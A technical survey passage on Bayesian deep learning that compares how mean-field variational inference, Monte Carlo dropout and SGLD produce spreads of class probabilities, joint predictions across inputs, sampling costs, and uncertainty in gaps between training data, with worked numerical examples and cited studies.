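
Without rescaling, the microcanonical sampler is much better than SGLD under ideal noise but worse under uneven noise. With rescaling, it is better than SGLD in all three cases, though slightly worse under ideal noise than without rescaling.

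The rescaled sampler still diverged on a network with 428,000 weights, so large networks needed a further change. An exact microcanonical path conserves energy, so any change in energy reveals a numerical error. The final version, pSMILE, adjusts its step size to keep these errors moderate and undoes any step whose error falls in the top 2% of the expected range. On CIFAR-10 it nearly matched the accuracy of cyclical SGLD (91.35% against 91.40%), and on the vision transformer it was more accurate (77.3% against 76.4%). Some bias remains because pSMILE estimates the noise of each weight separately and ignores correlations. Sommer and colleagues could not measure this bias against an exact posterior, because they had none for these networks.

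## What spread of class probabilities does each method give for the same input?

All three methods add noise to the logits, and the softmax turns that noise into a spread of class probabilities. The softmax is the same for every method, and it can turn large noise in the logits into almost no spread in the probabilities.

### From logit noise to probability noise

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference a between the two logits, and p = sigmoid(a). The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so a small change in the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. To first order, then,

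SD(p) ≈ p(1 − p) · SD(a)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99. If the logit has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the probability is about 0.125, 0.045 or 0.005. The same uncertainty in the logit therefore produces 25 times as much spread in the probability at 0.5 as at 0.99. The small spread at 0.99 correctly reflects that all the plausible weights agree on the class, but the spread of the logits is a better guide to how well the data determine the weights.

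With more than two classes, each probability depends on every logit. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (Daunizeau, 2017) gives the derivative of p_k as p_k(1 − p_k) with respect to its own logit and −p_k p_j with respect to the logit of another class j. The spread of each probability therefore depends on the correlations between logits as well as their variances. If two logits each have variance 1, their difference has variance 2 when they are independent and 0.2 when their correlation is 0.9.

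The first-order rule treats the sigmoid as a straight line. For a Gaussian logit with mean 0 and variance 0.9, it gives a standard deviation of 0.237 for the class probability, but numerical integration gives 0.200 because the sigmoid flattens on both sides. Daunizeau's closed formula gives 0.169, and a similar one in *Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning* (2021) gives 0.187. With mean 2 and variance 0.1, the true value is 0.034. The first-order rule is then the closest of the three at 0.033, while the closed formulas give 0.040 and 0.043.

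Noise also moves the average. For a Gaussian logit with mean m and variance s², the mean probability is about

sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

The derivation first replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative Gaussian curve Φ, rescaled to match its slope at zero, which gives Φ(√(π/8)·a). Averaging this over a Gaussian gives exactly Φ(m/√(8/π + s²)). Converting back to a sigmoid gives the formula. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) notes that this last step is unnecessary but improves accuracy in practice, perhaps because the sigmoid has thicker tails. Daunizeau fitted the constant to simulations and got 0.368 instead of π/8 ≈ 0.393, with relative errors below 2% for variances from 1/16 to 256.

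A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.881. If the logit is instead Gaussian with mean 2, the average probability is 0.877 for a variance of 0.1, 0.817 for a variance of 2, and 0.711 for a variance of 10. MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, called this pull towards one half "moderation" and found that it improved performance. With two classes and a Gaussian logit, averaging changes the confidence of a prediction but never the predicted class, because the Gaussian's symmetry keeps the average on the same side of one half as sigmoid(m).

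### One output, two weights

Suppose a two-class network computes its logit from two activations, a = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. The posterior over the two weights is Gaussian with mean (1, 1), variances of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.2, so the data determine the sum of the weights more precisely than their difference. Input A produces the activations (1, 1) and input B produces (1, −1), since the activations of a tanh layer can be negative. The mean logits are 2 for A and 0 for B.

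Under the exact posterior, the logit variance is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.1 for A and 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.9 for B. An ideal SGLD run, with tiny steps and unlimited time, gives the same variances. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) shows that the best mean-field variance for each weight is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. That entry is 11.1 here, so each weight gets a variance of 0.09 and both logits get 0.18. Dropout with a keep probability of 0.5 and rescaling sets each weight to 0 or 2, which gives both logits a variance of 2.

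The next table shows these as probabilities. The exact values come from listing all four masks for dropout and from numerical integration for the other methods.

| Input | Method | Logit variance | Average probability | SD, first order | SD, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exact posterior, ideal SGLD | 0.1 | 0.877 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| A | Mean-field | 0.18 | 0.874 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| A | Dropout | 2 | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
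| B | Exact posterior, ideal SGLD | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.237 | 0.200 |
| B | Mean-field | 0.18 | 0.500 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| B | Dropout | 2 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.269 |

Every method gives B more spread than A, but for different reasons. Under the exact posterior, B's spread is about six times A's, partly because the data provide less information about the difference of the weights. Under mean-field sampling it is about twice A's, and under dropout one and a half times. These last two methods give A and B the same logit variance, so the difference in spread comes entirely from the sigmoid and does not show which input the data cover better.

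### Why mean-field is too wide for one input and too narrow for the other

Independent draws lose the correlation between the weights, which makes their deviations mostly cancel for input A and add up for input B.

A different training objective would not help, because with independent weights the logit variance for both A and B is the sum of the two weight variances, so it can't be 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other. For example, keeping each weight's true variance of 0.25 gives 0.5 for both inputs, which is five times the correct value for A and just over half the correct value for B. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves a related general result: when weights are correlated, an independent distribution can't match both their individual variances and their individual precisions (the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance).

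Odgers and colleagues found that the two errors are linked, because the ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance, averaged over the principal axes of the posterior, is always 1. Here the axes are the directions of A and B, and the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. For two weights with equal variances and a correlation of −ρ, the ratios are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. With two weights, the mean-field variance along an axis can therefore never reach twice the exact variance, but it can be a tiny fraction of it. With P weights, the upper limit is P times the exact variance.

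Odgers and colleagues showed how large the excess can get by fitting a wavy curve with a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions. The exact posterior made very similar predictions with 16 functions and with 1,024. The mean-field predictions matched it well with 16 but were far too wide with 1,024. With 1,024 weights and inputs whose features were all equal, the mean-field prediction scored much worse than one that ignored weight uncertainty and used only the weights at the posterior peak.

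Variational inference is usually said to underestimate uncertainty, and this is true of the weights. Each weight has a variance of 0.09 under the mean-field approximation instead of the exact 0.25, and the mean-field ellipse covers 60% of the area of the exact one. Margossian and Saul prove that the area always shrinks when the posterior is a correlated Gaussian. In their experiments with other posteriors, some individual variances did not shrink, although the average did.

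The statement is false for the prediction on input A, and inputs like A are more common. The posterior is narrow in that direction because most training inputs lay along it. If these weights came from a linear regression with a prior variance of 1, the training inputs had about 16 times as much of their squared length along A as along B. For inputs with that mix, scaled to the length of A and B, the average output variance is 0.148 under the exact posterior and 0.18 under the mean-field approximation. For inputs spread evenly over all directions, the averages are 0.5 and 0.18. A cold posterior would need a temperature of 0.56 to match the exact variance for A and 5 to match it for B.

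### Dropout noise depends on how many units share the work

The dropout variance of 2 is so large because the network has only two units. If we replace each unit with 50 copies that share its weight equally, the network can still compute the same functions, and with a suitably adjusted prior the exact variances are still 0.1 and 0.9. But the dropout variance falls to 0.04 for both inputs, which is too small in each case.

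Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived the dropout variance of a linear network without rescaling, and tested the formula with 500 units. The network had to predict a constant from 3,200 noisy targets with an average of 10. Their formula contains the dropout rate, the number of units and the square of the average target, but neither the amount of data nor its noise:

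| Dropout rate | Predicted variance | Measured, target SD 1 | Measured, target SD 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The paper attributes the gaps to sampling noise, but it used a million forward passes, which would make the sampling error in the measured variances tiny. A more likely cause is that noisier targets left the weights slightly unequal, since unequal weights with the same sum give a larger variance. Still, the rate had a much larger effect than a tenfold change in target noise.

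The spread under dropout can also depend on whether the last layer has a bias term. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small nonlinear network on 32,000 noisy examples of a constant function. With a bias term, training drove the weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, which dropout doesn't affect, so the spread vanished. Without one, a network trained on the same data had a steady spread that grew with the dropout rate.

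Dropout training would also not have produced weights of 1 in the two-weight example. If it minimises a quadratic loss with the shape of this posterior while the masks are on, both weights shrink to 0.64. The logit variance is then 0.83 for both inputs, and the probability spread is 0.155 for A and 0.200 for B. The spread for B equals the exact one only by coincidence. Changing the keep probability while holding the weights at 1 can't match both inputs either, because the match occurs at 0.95 for A and 0.69 for B.

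### What a finite step does to SGLD

Real SGLD runs use steps large enough for minibatch noise to widen the distribution. For smooth posteriors with a single peak, Brosse and colleagues worked out the covariance of the iterates to leading order in the step size. Their result becomes simple if the gradients of single examples vary in proportion to the curvature, as they roughly do when the model is correct:

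covariance of the iterates ≈ posterior covariance + (γN/2n) · I

As before, γ is half the step size and n is the batch size; I is the identity matrix. Minibatches add the same variance in every direction, regardless of how wide the posterior is there.

Suppose the step size makes minibatch noise as strong as the injected noise in the steepest direction, which is ten times the level at which Welling and Teh begin saving iterates. This adds a variance of 0.05 per weight and 0.1 per logit. A's logit variance doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, while B's rises only from 0.9 to 1.0. The probability spread becomes 0.050 for A, against an ideal 0.034, and 0.208 for B, against an ideal 0.200. Compared with mean-field sampling, the error is about the same for A and much smaller for B. The bias is therefore largest for the inputs that the data determine best. Here both spreads are too large, although a run too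 short to cross the wide direction would make B's too small.

### The shape of the spread

Two methods can have the same standard deviation but distribute their draws quite differently. The two Gaussian columns below show the range containing the middle 90% of the draws, and the dropout column lists every possible value.

| Input | Exact posterior, ideal SGLD | Mean-field | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
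| A | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.50 (a quarter of draws), 0.88 (half), 0.98 (a quarter) |
| B | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.12 (a quarter of draws), 0.50 (half), 0.88 (a quarter) |

Mean-field sampling gives a smooth curve with one peak for each of the two inputs. With two units, dropout can give at most four different values, and here it gives three because two of the masks lead to the same logit. A bank of SGLD iterates also gives a finite number of values, but they cluster where the posterior probability is concentrated, and a longer run adds more values that bring their distribution closer to a smooth curve.

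Le Folgoc and colleagues object that the layout of the dropout draws comes from the method and not from the data, and the dropout values for A illustrate this. The values 0.50 and 0.98 come from the weight settings (0, 0) and (2, 2), where the posterior density is about two billionths of its peak. Half of the dropout draws therefore use weights that the data have practically ruled out. The other half use (2, 0) or (0, 2), where the density is 11% of the peak and A gets exactly the probability it has at the posterior mean. With many units, the gaps between the values disappear and the distribution of the logit approaches a Gaussian, but its width still depends on the keep probability and the number of units.

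Two peaks in the probabilities can come from a posterior with either one mode or two. Gal and Ghahramani expected dropout's predictions to have many peaks because the distribution of each weight column has two, but the sigmoid can also produce two peaks on its own. It does so when a Gaussian logit has mean 0 and variance above 2. If B's activations double to (2, −2), for example, the exact logit variance rises to 3.6, and the smooth, single-peaked posterior gives probabilities that peak at about 0.03 and 0.97.

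### What makes the spread grow or shrink

Under every method, the logit noise grows in proportion to the activations, but the spread of probabilities can rise or fall. Under the exact posterior, doubling B's activations raises its spread from 0.200 to 0.306. Doubling A's activations lowers its spread from 0.034 to 0.015, because the mean logit rises to 4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Under dropout, A's spread rises from 0.184 to 0.211. Both units are off in a quarter of the dropout draws, and the probability in those draws stays at 0.5 however large the activations become. The average probability for A therefore cannot exceed 0.875 under dropout, while it approaches 1 under the exact posterior.

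The methods differ more in how their variances change as the training set grows. If the training set grows tenfold and the prior is weak enough to ignore, the exact logit variances fall to 0.01 and 0.09, and the mean-field variance falls to 0.018 for both inputs. SGLD gives 0.11 and 0.19 because, with a step size proportional to 1/N, minibatches still add 0.1 to each variance. More data can't bring either figure below 0.1. Dropout still gives 2 for both inputs as long as the weights and the keep probability stay the same.

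In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) describe a fixed dropout rate as a degeneracy, because the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. They also trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to learn their dropout rates on noisy points from a straight line. As the number of points grew from 10 to 10,000, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread fell too. Both should fall with more data, but the rate responds weakly. Going from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the noise of each weight relative to its size, whereas a thousand times more data would normally make a posterior about 32 times narrower.

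The main settings also have large effects on the spread. In the two-weight example, with a prior variance of 1, multiplying the KL term by 0.1 reduces the mean-field logit variance from 0.18 to 0.02. Raising the keep probability from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the dropout variance from 2 to 0.22. Halving the step size or doubling the batch size halves SGLD's excess variance, from 0.1 to 0.05.

| | Mean-field variational | Monte Carlo dropout | SGLD |
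|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the logit noise | The learned σ of each weight and the activations | The keep probability and the size of each unit's contribution | The posterior covariance, plus minibatch noise |
| More data | Less noise in the weights that the data constrain | Little change at a fixed rate, less noise if the rate falls | Less noise, down to a floor if the step is proportional to 1/N |
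| Larger activations | Logit SD grows in proportion | Logit SD grows in proportion | Logit SD grows in proportion |
| Main setting | A narrower prior or a smaller KL weight reduces the noise | A higher keep probability reduces the noise | A smaller step or a larger batch reduces the excess, but small steps explore slowly |

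## Is the randomness shared between inputs, and how many draws are enough?

One draw of the weights defines a function that gives class probabilities for every input. Some programs draw separate weights for each input in a batch, so the outputs of one pass come from many different functions. This doesn't change the spread of predictions for any single input, but it changes how the predictions for different inputs vary together.

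### Two inputs, one draw or two

Suppose the posterior contains just two networks, each with probability one half. The first gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 for both of two inputs, and the second gives it 0.1 for both. A program can either run both inputs through the same randomly chosen network or choose a network separately for each input:

| | Same network for both | Separate choice for each |
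|---|---|---|
| Average probability, each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation, each input | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Covariance between the two probabilities | 0.16 | 0 |
| Probability that both labels are class 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information between both labels and the weights | 0.74 bits | 1.06 bits |

The probability that both labels are class 1 is 0.41 (the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1) if the inputs share a network, but 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) if a network is chosen separately for each. The top two rows are identical, so no test on single inputs could detect this difference.

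### Which methods share the draw

A saved SGLD network automatically uses the same weights for every input. A variational network does so if the program samples the weights once and uses them for the whole batch. To reuse that draw for a later batch, the program must store the sampled weights or the random seed that produced them.

Two common training techniques remove the sharing. Their purpose is to reduce the noise in minibatch gradients. If all M examples in a minibatch use the same sampled weights, their errors are correlated, and the variance of the average is

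Var/M + ((M − 1)/M)·Cov

where Var is the variance for one example and Cov is the covariance between two. With M = 100, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.1, this is 0.109. Without the covariance it would be 0.01.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, remove the covariance by sampling a layer's outputs instead of its weights. For activations a_i, the output is

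b = Σ_i a_i μ_i + ζ·√(Σ_i a_i² σ_i²)

with a fresh standard normal number ζ for every output of every example. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 1,000 random numbers per example, whereas a separate weight matrix for each example would take a million. For one example, the outputs have exactly the distribution that sampled weights would give, but two examples no longer have any noise in common. The technique is exact only for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so the noise at those positions should be correlated.

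*Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018), which also works for convolutional layers, draws one matrix of weight noise for the whole minibatch and flips the signs of its entries differently for each example. The signs come from two random vectors of +1s and −1s, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. If the noise is symmetric around zero and independent between weights, each example's noise has the same distribution after the flips. The noise in two examples is uncorrelated but not independent, because the weight perturbations have the same sizes. A forward pass takes about twice as long as with shared noise.

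Standard dropout layers also draw a separate mask for each example. Kingma and colleagues write the noise as a matrix with one row per example, and most software implements dropout that way. To get one function per draw, an engineer has to apply the same mask to every input.

### When the covariance matters

The covariance between predictions for different inputs matters when a decision depends on several predictions at once. It does not affect accuracy, calibration or the spread of predictions for a single input.

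One such decision is which examples a person should label. A common rule picks the inputs with the highest mutual information. If the program picks ten at a time, it may choose ten near-copies of one image, even though one label would be enough for all of them. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) instead scores the whole batch by the mutual information between all its labels and the weights. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that the sum of the single scores exceeds this joint score by exactly the information that the labels share, which is 0.32 bits in the two-input example. Separate masks would hide this shared information, and the joint score would be no better than the sum.

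Kirsch and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo dropout with the same masks for all inputs. On a version of MNIST with three slightly different copies of each image, the usual rule did worse than choosing at random, while the joint score still worked well. On ordinary MNIST, the joint score needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and the usual rule needed 250. The joint score takes a lot of computation for larger batches, because ten images with ten classes have 10^10 possible combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues enumerated the combinations for roughly the first four images and sampled them after that. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) adapts batch selection to a limited labelling budget and also uses Monte Carlo dropout.

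Thompson sampling, a way of choosing actions under uncertainty, also needs shared draws. The agent draws one function from its posterior and takes the action that this function rates highest. If the ratings of 1,000 actions all rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 1, a shared draw moves every rating by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. With separate noise for each action, the largest of the 1,000 noise values is about 3.2, which can easily outweigh real differences between the actions.

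Errors in sums can be just as large. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 scans an average probability of 0.5 of showing a disease, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities all move together, the number of positive scans has a standard deviation of about 101. If the program used separate draws for each scan, it would calculate a standard deviation of about 16, nearly all of it from the randomness of the labels.

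### The Neural Testbed

Good joint predictions require sharing the draw, but sharing it isn't enough, because the functions drawn may be poor samples of the posterior. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *The Neural Testbed*, and they illustrate the problem with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but one toss of the second coin reveals all its future results. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should therefore toss the second coin first, but a prediction for a single toss gives no reason to choose it.

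The benchmark generates its classification problems with random networks. Each problem has two input features, two classes and between 1 and 1,000 training examples, with three levels of label noise. Because the true label probabilities are known, the benchmark can measure the KL divergence between them and a method's predictions. It does this for one test input and for the joint labels of ten. Osband and colleagues tuned every method on a weighted sum of the two losses:

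| Method | Accuracy | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| SGLD | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

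A hypermodel turns a short random vector into a full set of weights. Random prior functions are fixed, untrained networks added to each member of an ensemble to keep the members different.

A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss should be about ten times its loss for one input. Dropout and Bayes by Backprop did no better than that. SGLD's joint loss was 31% lower than the single network's, although its loss for one input was only 5% lower. Separate masks for each input don't explain dropout's result, because the benchmark's published procedure runs all ten inputs through each sampled network. Tuning could also have set the dropout rate to zero, which gives an ordinary network, so the result suggests that no rate in the search helped much.

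SGLD's advantage took orders of magnitude more computation. Each run had 500,000 steps for a problem with two input features, and saving every thousandth network after the first 100,000 steps gave 400 networks. The ensemble with prior functions had a different advantage, since those functions came from the same random process as the true answers.

Osband and colleagues then used the methods for Thompson sampling with 1,000 actions described by 50 features. Over 50,000 decisions, methods with a lower joint loss on the benchmark lost much less reward, while the loss for one input had no significant relationship with reward. They left out SGLD, the best method on the benchmark, because it would have taken too much computation.

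With many input features, ten random test inputs usually have too little in common for the joint loss to separate the methods. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) found this at 100 features. It then picked two random inputs and filled all ten places with repeats of them, and the large differences between methods returned. Repeating only one input would not work, because a method could then get a perfect score by giving every input the same random probability. On ten real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, no method was significantly better than an ordinary network at predicting single labels, but the joint losses differed widely. These joint losses had a correlation of 0.94 with those on the artificial problems.

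*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that an epinet, a small add-on network with a random input, gives better joint predictions on the benchmark with less computation. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) calls the benchmark's tasks small-scale and artificial, and the 2022 study left out ImageNet and language models.

### How many independent draws?

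The standard error of an average of T independent draws is SD/√T, so reducing it to 0.01 takes (SD/0.01)² draws. For input A in the two-weight example, that is about 12 draws from the exact posterior, 22 from the mean-field approximation and 340 from dropout. For input B, the corresponding numbers are about 400, 100 and 720. A wider spread takes more draws to average out, whether or not the width is correct. A probability can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 2,500 draws are always enough for a standard error of 0.01.

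If the draws are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation estimated from T draws has a relative error of about 1/√(2T), which is 22% for ten draws and 7% for a hundred. The estimated mutual information is also too low on average, by a fraction of about 1/T when the spread is small, or about 10% for ten draws.

Joint predictions can need many more draws than single-input predictions. Suppose one network in a hundred gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of ten inputs, and the rest give 0.5. The joint probability of the ten correct labels is then about 0.0045, and 78% of it comes from the rare network. Fifty draws would miss that network 61% of the time. For a single input, missing it would lower the probability only from 0.504 to 0.500.

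### Correlated draws from SGLD

SGLD iterates aren't independent, so a bank of T networks is worth fewer than T draws. The effective sample size is

T / (1 + 2 Σ_k ρ_k)

where ρ_k is the correlation between predictions from networks k places apart in the bank. The denominator is the autocorrelation time. If it is 10, then 100 saved iterates are worth about 10 independent draws. The error of the average is then about three times as large as for 100 independent draws.

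In the earlier example with a step of 0.001/N, the chain took 1,000 steps to lose most of its correlation with its starting position. If the program saves a network every 100 steps, consecutive saved networks have a correlation of 0.90, and 1,000 of them are equivalent to about 50 independent draws. Keeping only every tenth saved network leaves 100, which are still equivalent to about 46.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue for wider use of sampling in *Position* and advise against such thinning. They recommend saving most or all of the networks, since disk space is cheap, and compressing the collection later. That makes sense for storage, but in this example, using all 1,000 networks for every prediction would take ten times the computation and add almost no precision.

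The effective sample size also depends on the input. In the same worked case, a weight that the data don't constrain would take 60 million steps to lose its correlation with its starting value. The bank of 1,000 networks covers only 100,000 steps, so it provides about one effective draw for an input that depends mainly on this weight. The formula can't detect this problem if the correlations are estimated from the same short run, nor can it detect modes that the chain never reached. Sommer and Rügamer warn that standard convergence checks are often misleading for neural networks, because different weights can produce the same function.

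Repeating a variational or dropout prediction with new draws shows how large the sampling error is. A stored bank of SGLD samples gives the same answer every time, which can make the prediction look more precise than it is. Running a second chain from a different starting point gives a better idea of the error.

### Storage and computation

Ferianc, Maji and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, compare the costs of Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and a sampler closely related to SGLD that adds momentum. For a network with 11 million weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, the costs work out as follows:

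| | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field variational | Bank of 100 SGLD networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | 11 million | 22 million | 1.1 billion |
| Storage | 44 MB | 88 MB | 4.4 GB |
| Random numbers for each draw | One zero or one per masked unit | One Gaussian number per weight | None |
| Forward passes for 100 draws | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bank avoids the need to generate random numbers, but the computer has to load a new set of weights for each pass. Dropout can take much less computation than the table suggests if only the last layer uses it, as in the rotated-digit experiment, because the program can then compute the earlier layers once and reuse the result.

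Ferianc and colleagues cut storage to a quarter by converting the weights to 8-bit integers. They found no significant loss of accuracy or quality of uncertainty for any of the three methods. Below 8 bits, the saved networks were the most sensitive to rounding the weights. The conversion also included training each saved network for ten more epochs, which could move its weights away from the values the sampler reached.

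### Predicting with fewer passes

Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total work. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (Özdemir, Streit and colleagues, 2026) splits the draws for variational and dropout networks across several graphics processors. Each processor receives the same batch of data but uses its own random seed. When the number of draws increased in proportion to the number of processors, the running time stayed almost constant. For a fixed amount of work, the usual approach of splitting the data was faster. The method is mainly for training, which took fewer epochs when each processor also altered the same images in a different random way.

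Distillation replaces the bank of saved iterates with a single network. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015) introduced this for SGLD. While the SGLD chain runs, a second "student" network learns to match the class probabilities of the current iterate. Over many iterates, it learns the average of these probabilities, so the program doesn't need to save the iterates. Each prediction then takes one pass, but an ordinary student returns only the averaged probabilities, not their spread or the covariance between predictions for different inputs.

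Sommer and Rügamer think the compression of saved networks has been neglected. They estimate that predicting with a modern sampled network can take up to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary one, even when the work runs in parallel. They propose compressing a large bank into a smaller, more informative set of networks, which could preserve some of the disagreement that a single student loses. They mention choosing or weighting the most useful samples and training a generative model to produce new weights. To compare such methods, they call for shared collections of posterior samples, and they say that suitable software for storing, compressing and using large banks is also missing.

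A variational network can make predictions without sampling. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, pass a mean and a variance through the network, as Klein did, instead of individual draws. They assume that each layer's weights are independent of its inputs and replace each nonlinear function with its tangent at the mean. This gives a Gaussian for the logits, which a standard approximation converts into class probabilities. If correlations between units are also ignored, computation grows with network size as it does in an ordinary pass.

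Li and colleagues compared the single pass with 50 draws from a mean-field posterior fitted by IVON to part of a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, both were 88.5% accurate, but the single pass had a lower loss (0.451 against 0.568) and a lower calibration error (0.023 against 0.047). The comparison gives the single pass an advantage, because they adjusted its variance on validation data and don't report doing the same for sampling. On one set of medical images, 1,000 draws from a smaller network gave a lower loss and calibration error than the single pass.

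The approximation can also fail badly. With GPT-2 and a Laplace posterior, the single pass was 41.6% accurate at recognising paraphrases, compared with 66.5% for sampling. Li and colleagues note that the tangent becomes less accurate as the noise grows, and that the independence assumption may be harmful in residual connections. They also ignore the uncertainty in two of the three weight matrices in attention layers.

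The method needs a Gaussian or similar distribution over the weights, so it can't use stored SGLD iterates directly. It also produces a separate Gaussian for each input. To get the covariance between the predictions for two inputs, a program would have to pass both inputs through the network together and track how their activations covary under the shared weights.

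## Does the spread grow away from the training data?

Draws from a posterior should agree where training examples determine the answer and disagree where examples are missing. A new input may lack nearby examples because it lies in a gap between two clusters of training data, or far outside all of them, like a photograph of a shoe given to a network trained on handwritten digits. It may also be a corrupted version of a familiar input, such as a digit with added noise. The noisy digit still has a correct label, so both accuracy and uncertainty matter, but the shoe has none, so a digit classifier can at best give an uncertain prediction.

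### Gaps between clusters

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied gaps in the training data for regression, where the network has a real-valued output f(x). They prove that with one hidden layer of ReLU units, neither a mean-field Gaussian nor dropout can give f(x) a high variance in the middle of certain gaps if the variance is low on both sides. Their theorems also cover the logit of a two-class network.

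The proof for dropout assumes that the masks act on the hidden units but not on the inputs. Every draw then has the same hidden activations, and only the output weights w_i vary. They vary independently, so

Var[f(x)] = Σ_i Var[w_i]·max(0, a_i(x))² + Var[b]

where a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i and b is the output bias. Each a_i is a linear function of x, so its squared ReLU is flat on one side of a boundary and rises like a parabola on the other. Such a curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is convex too. The variance anywhere between two inputs is therefore at most the larger of the variances at those inputs.

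Under a mean-field Gaussian, the first-layer weights vary as well. The total variance is then the average of the expression above, which is still convex, plus a term for the noise from the first layer, Σ_i μ_i² Var[max(0, a_i(x))], where μ_i is the mean of output weight i. This second term need not be convex. On some line segments, however, each unit contributes no more at an inner point than at one particular end. For some units that is the left end and for others the right, so the two ends together limit the total:

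Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

This holds when the segment from p to q passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than either end. It also holds for segments that cross a plane x_d = 0 at a right angle, if r is closer to the plane than p and q are. With a standard deviation of 0.1 at both ends, the standard deviation at r can't exceed 0.14.

Both proofs depend only on the form of the approximating distribution, so a different prior or a better optimiser would not remove the limit. The exact posterior is not limited in this way. Foong and colleagues compared the methods on two clusters of points in two dimensions, using a network with 50 hidden units. They used HMC and a Gaussian process as references. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that allows exact calculation, and a very wide Bayesian network approaches one. The two references were almost indistinguishable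 and were much less certain between the clusters than at them, whereas the mean-field and dropout networks were equally confident in both places.

### What depth allows and what training finds

The limit disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that a large enough network can then match any continuous mean function g and any continuous, non-negative variance function h as closely as desired, with either approximation. Their construction for the mean-field case has two units in the second hidden layer. With almost no noise in the earlier weights, one unit computes g minus its lowest value and the other computes √h. The first unit's output weight is 1 with almost no noise, and the output bias adds the lowest value back. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds nothing to the mean and adds (√h)² = h to the variance.

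The result fails for dropout if the masks also act on the inputs, as the full variational interpretation of dropout requires. Some masks then remove every input feature, so the network gives the same output for all inputs. If this happens with probability π and the mean predictions for two inputs differ by d, the variances of the two predictions must add up to at least πd²/2. With one input feature, a dropout rate of 0.15 and means 2 apart, this lower bound is 0.3.

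Training usually doesn't find the distributions that exist according to the theorem. On the two-cluster problem, mean-field and dropout networks often had a standard deviation about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters. More layers did not fix this. Foong and colleagues then started variational training from a weight distribution whose predictions already matched the mean and variance of a reference with a large spread in the gap. Training removed the extra variance, so the objective causes at least part of the problem.

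The error can make uncertainty worse than useless for choosing data. Foong and colleagues used a 14-feature dataset on ship engines, started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. The table shows the error afterwards (a prediction of zero everywhere would score about 1):

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, random / chosen | Mean-field, random / chosen | Dropout, random / chosen |
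|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.94 | 0.22 / 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.15 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.35 | 0.43 / 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.45 |

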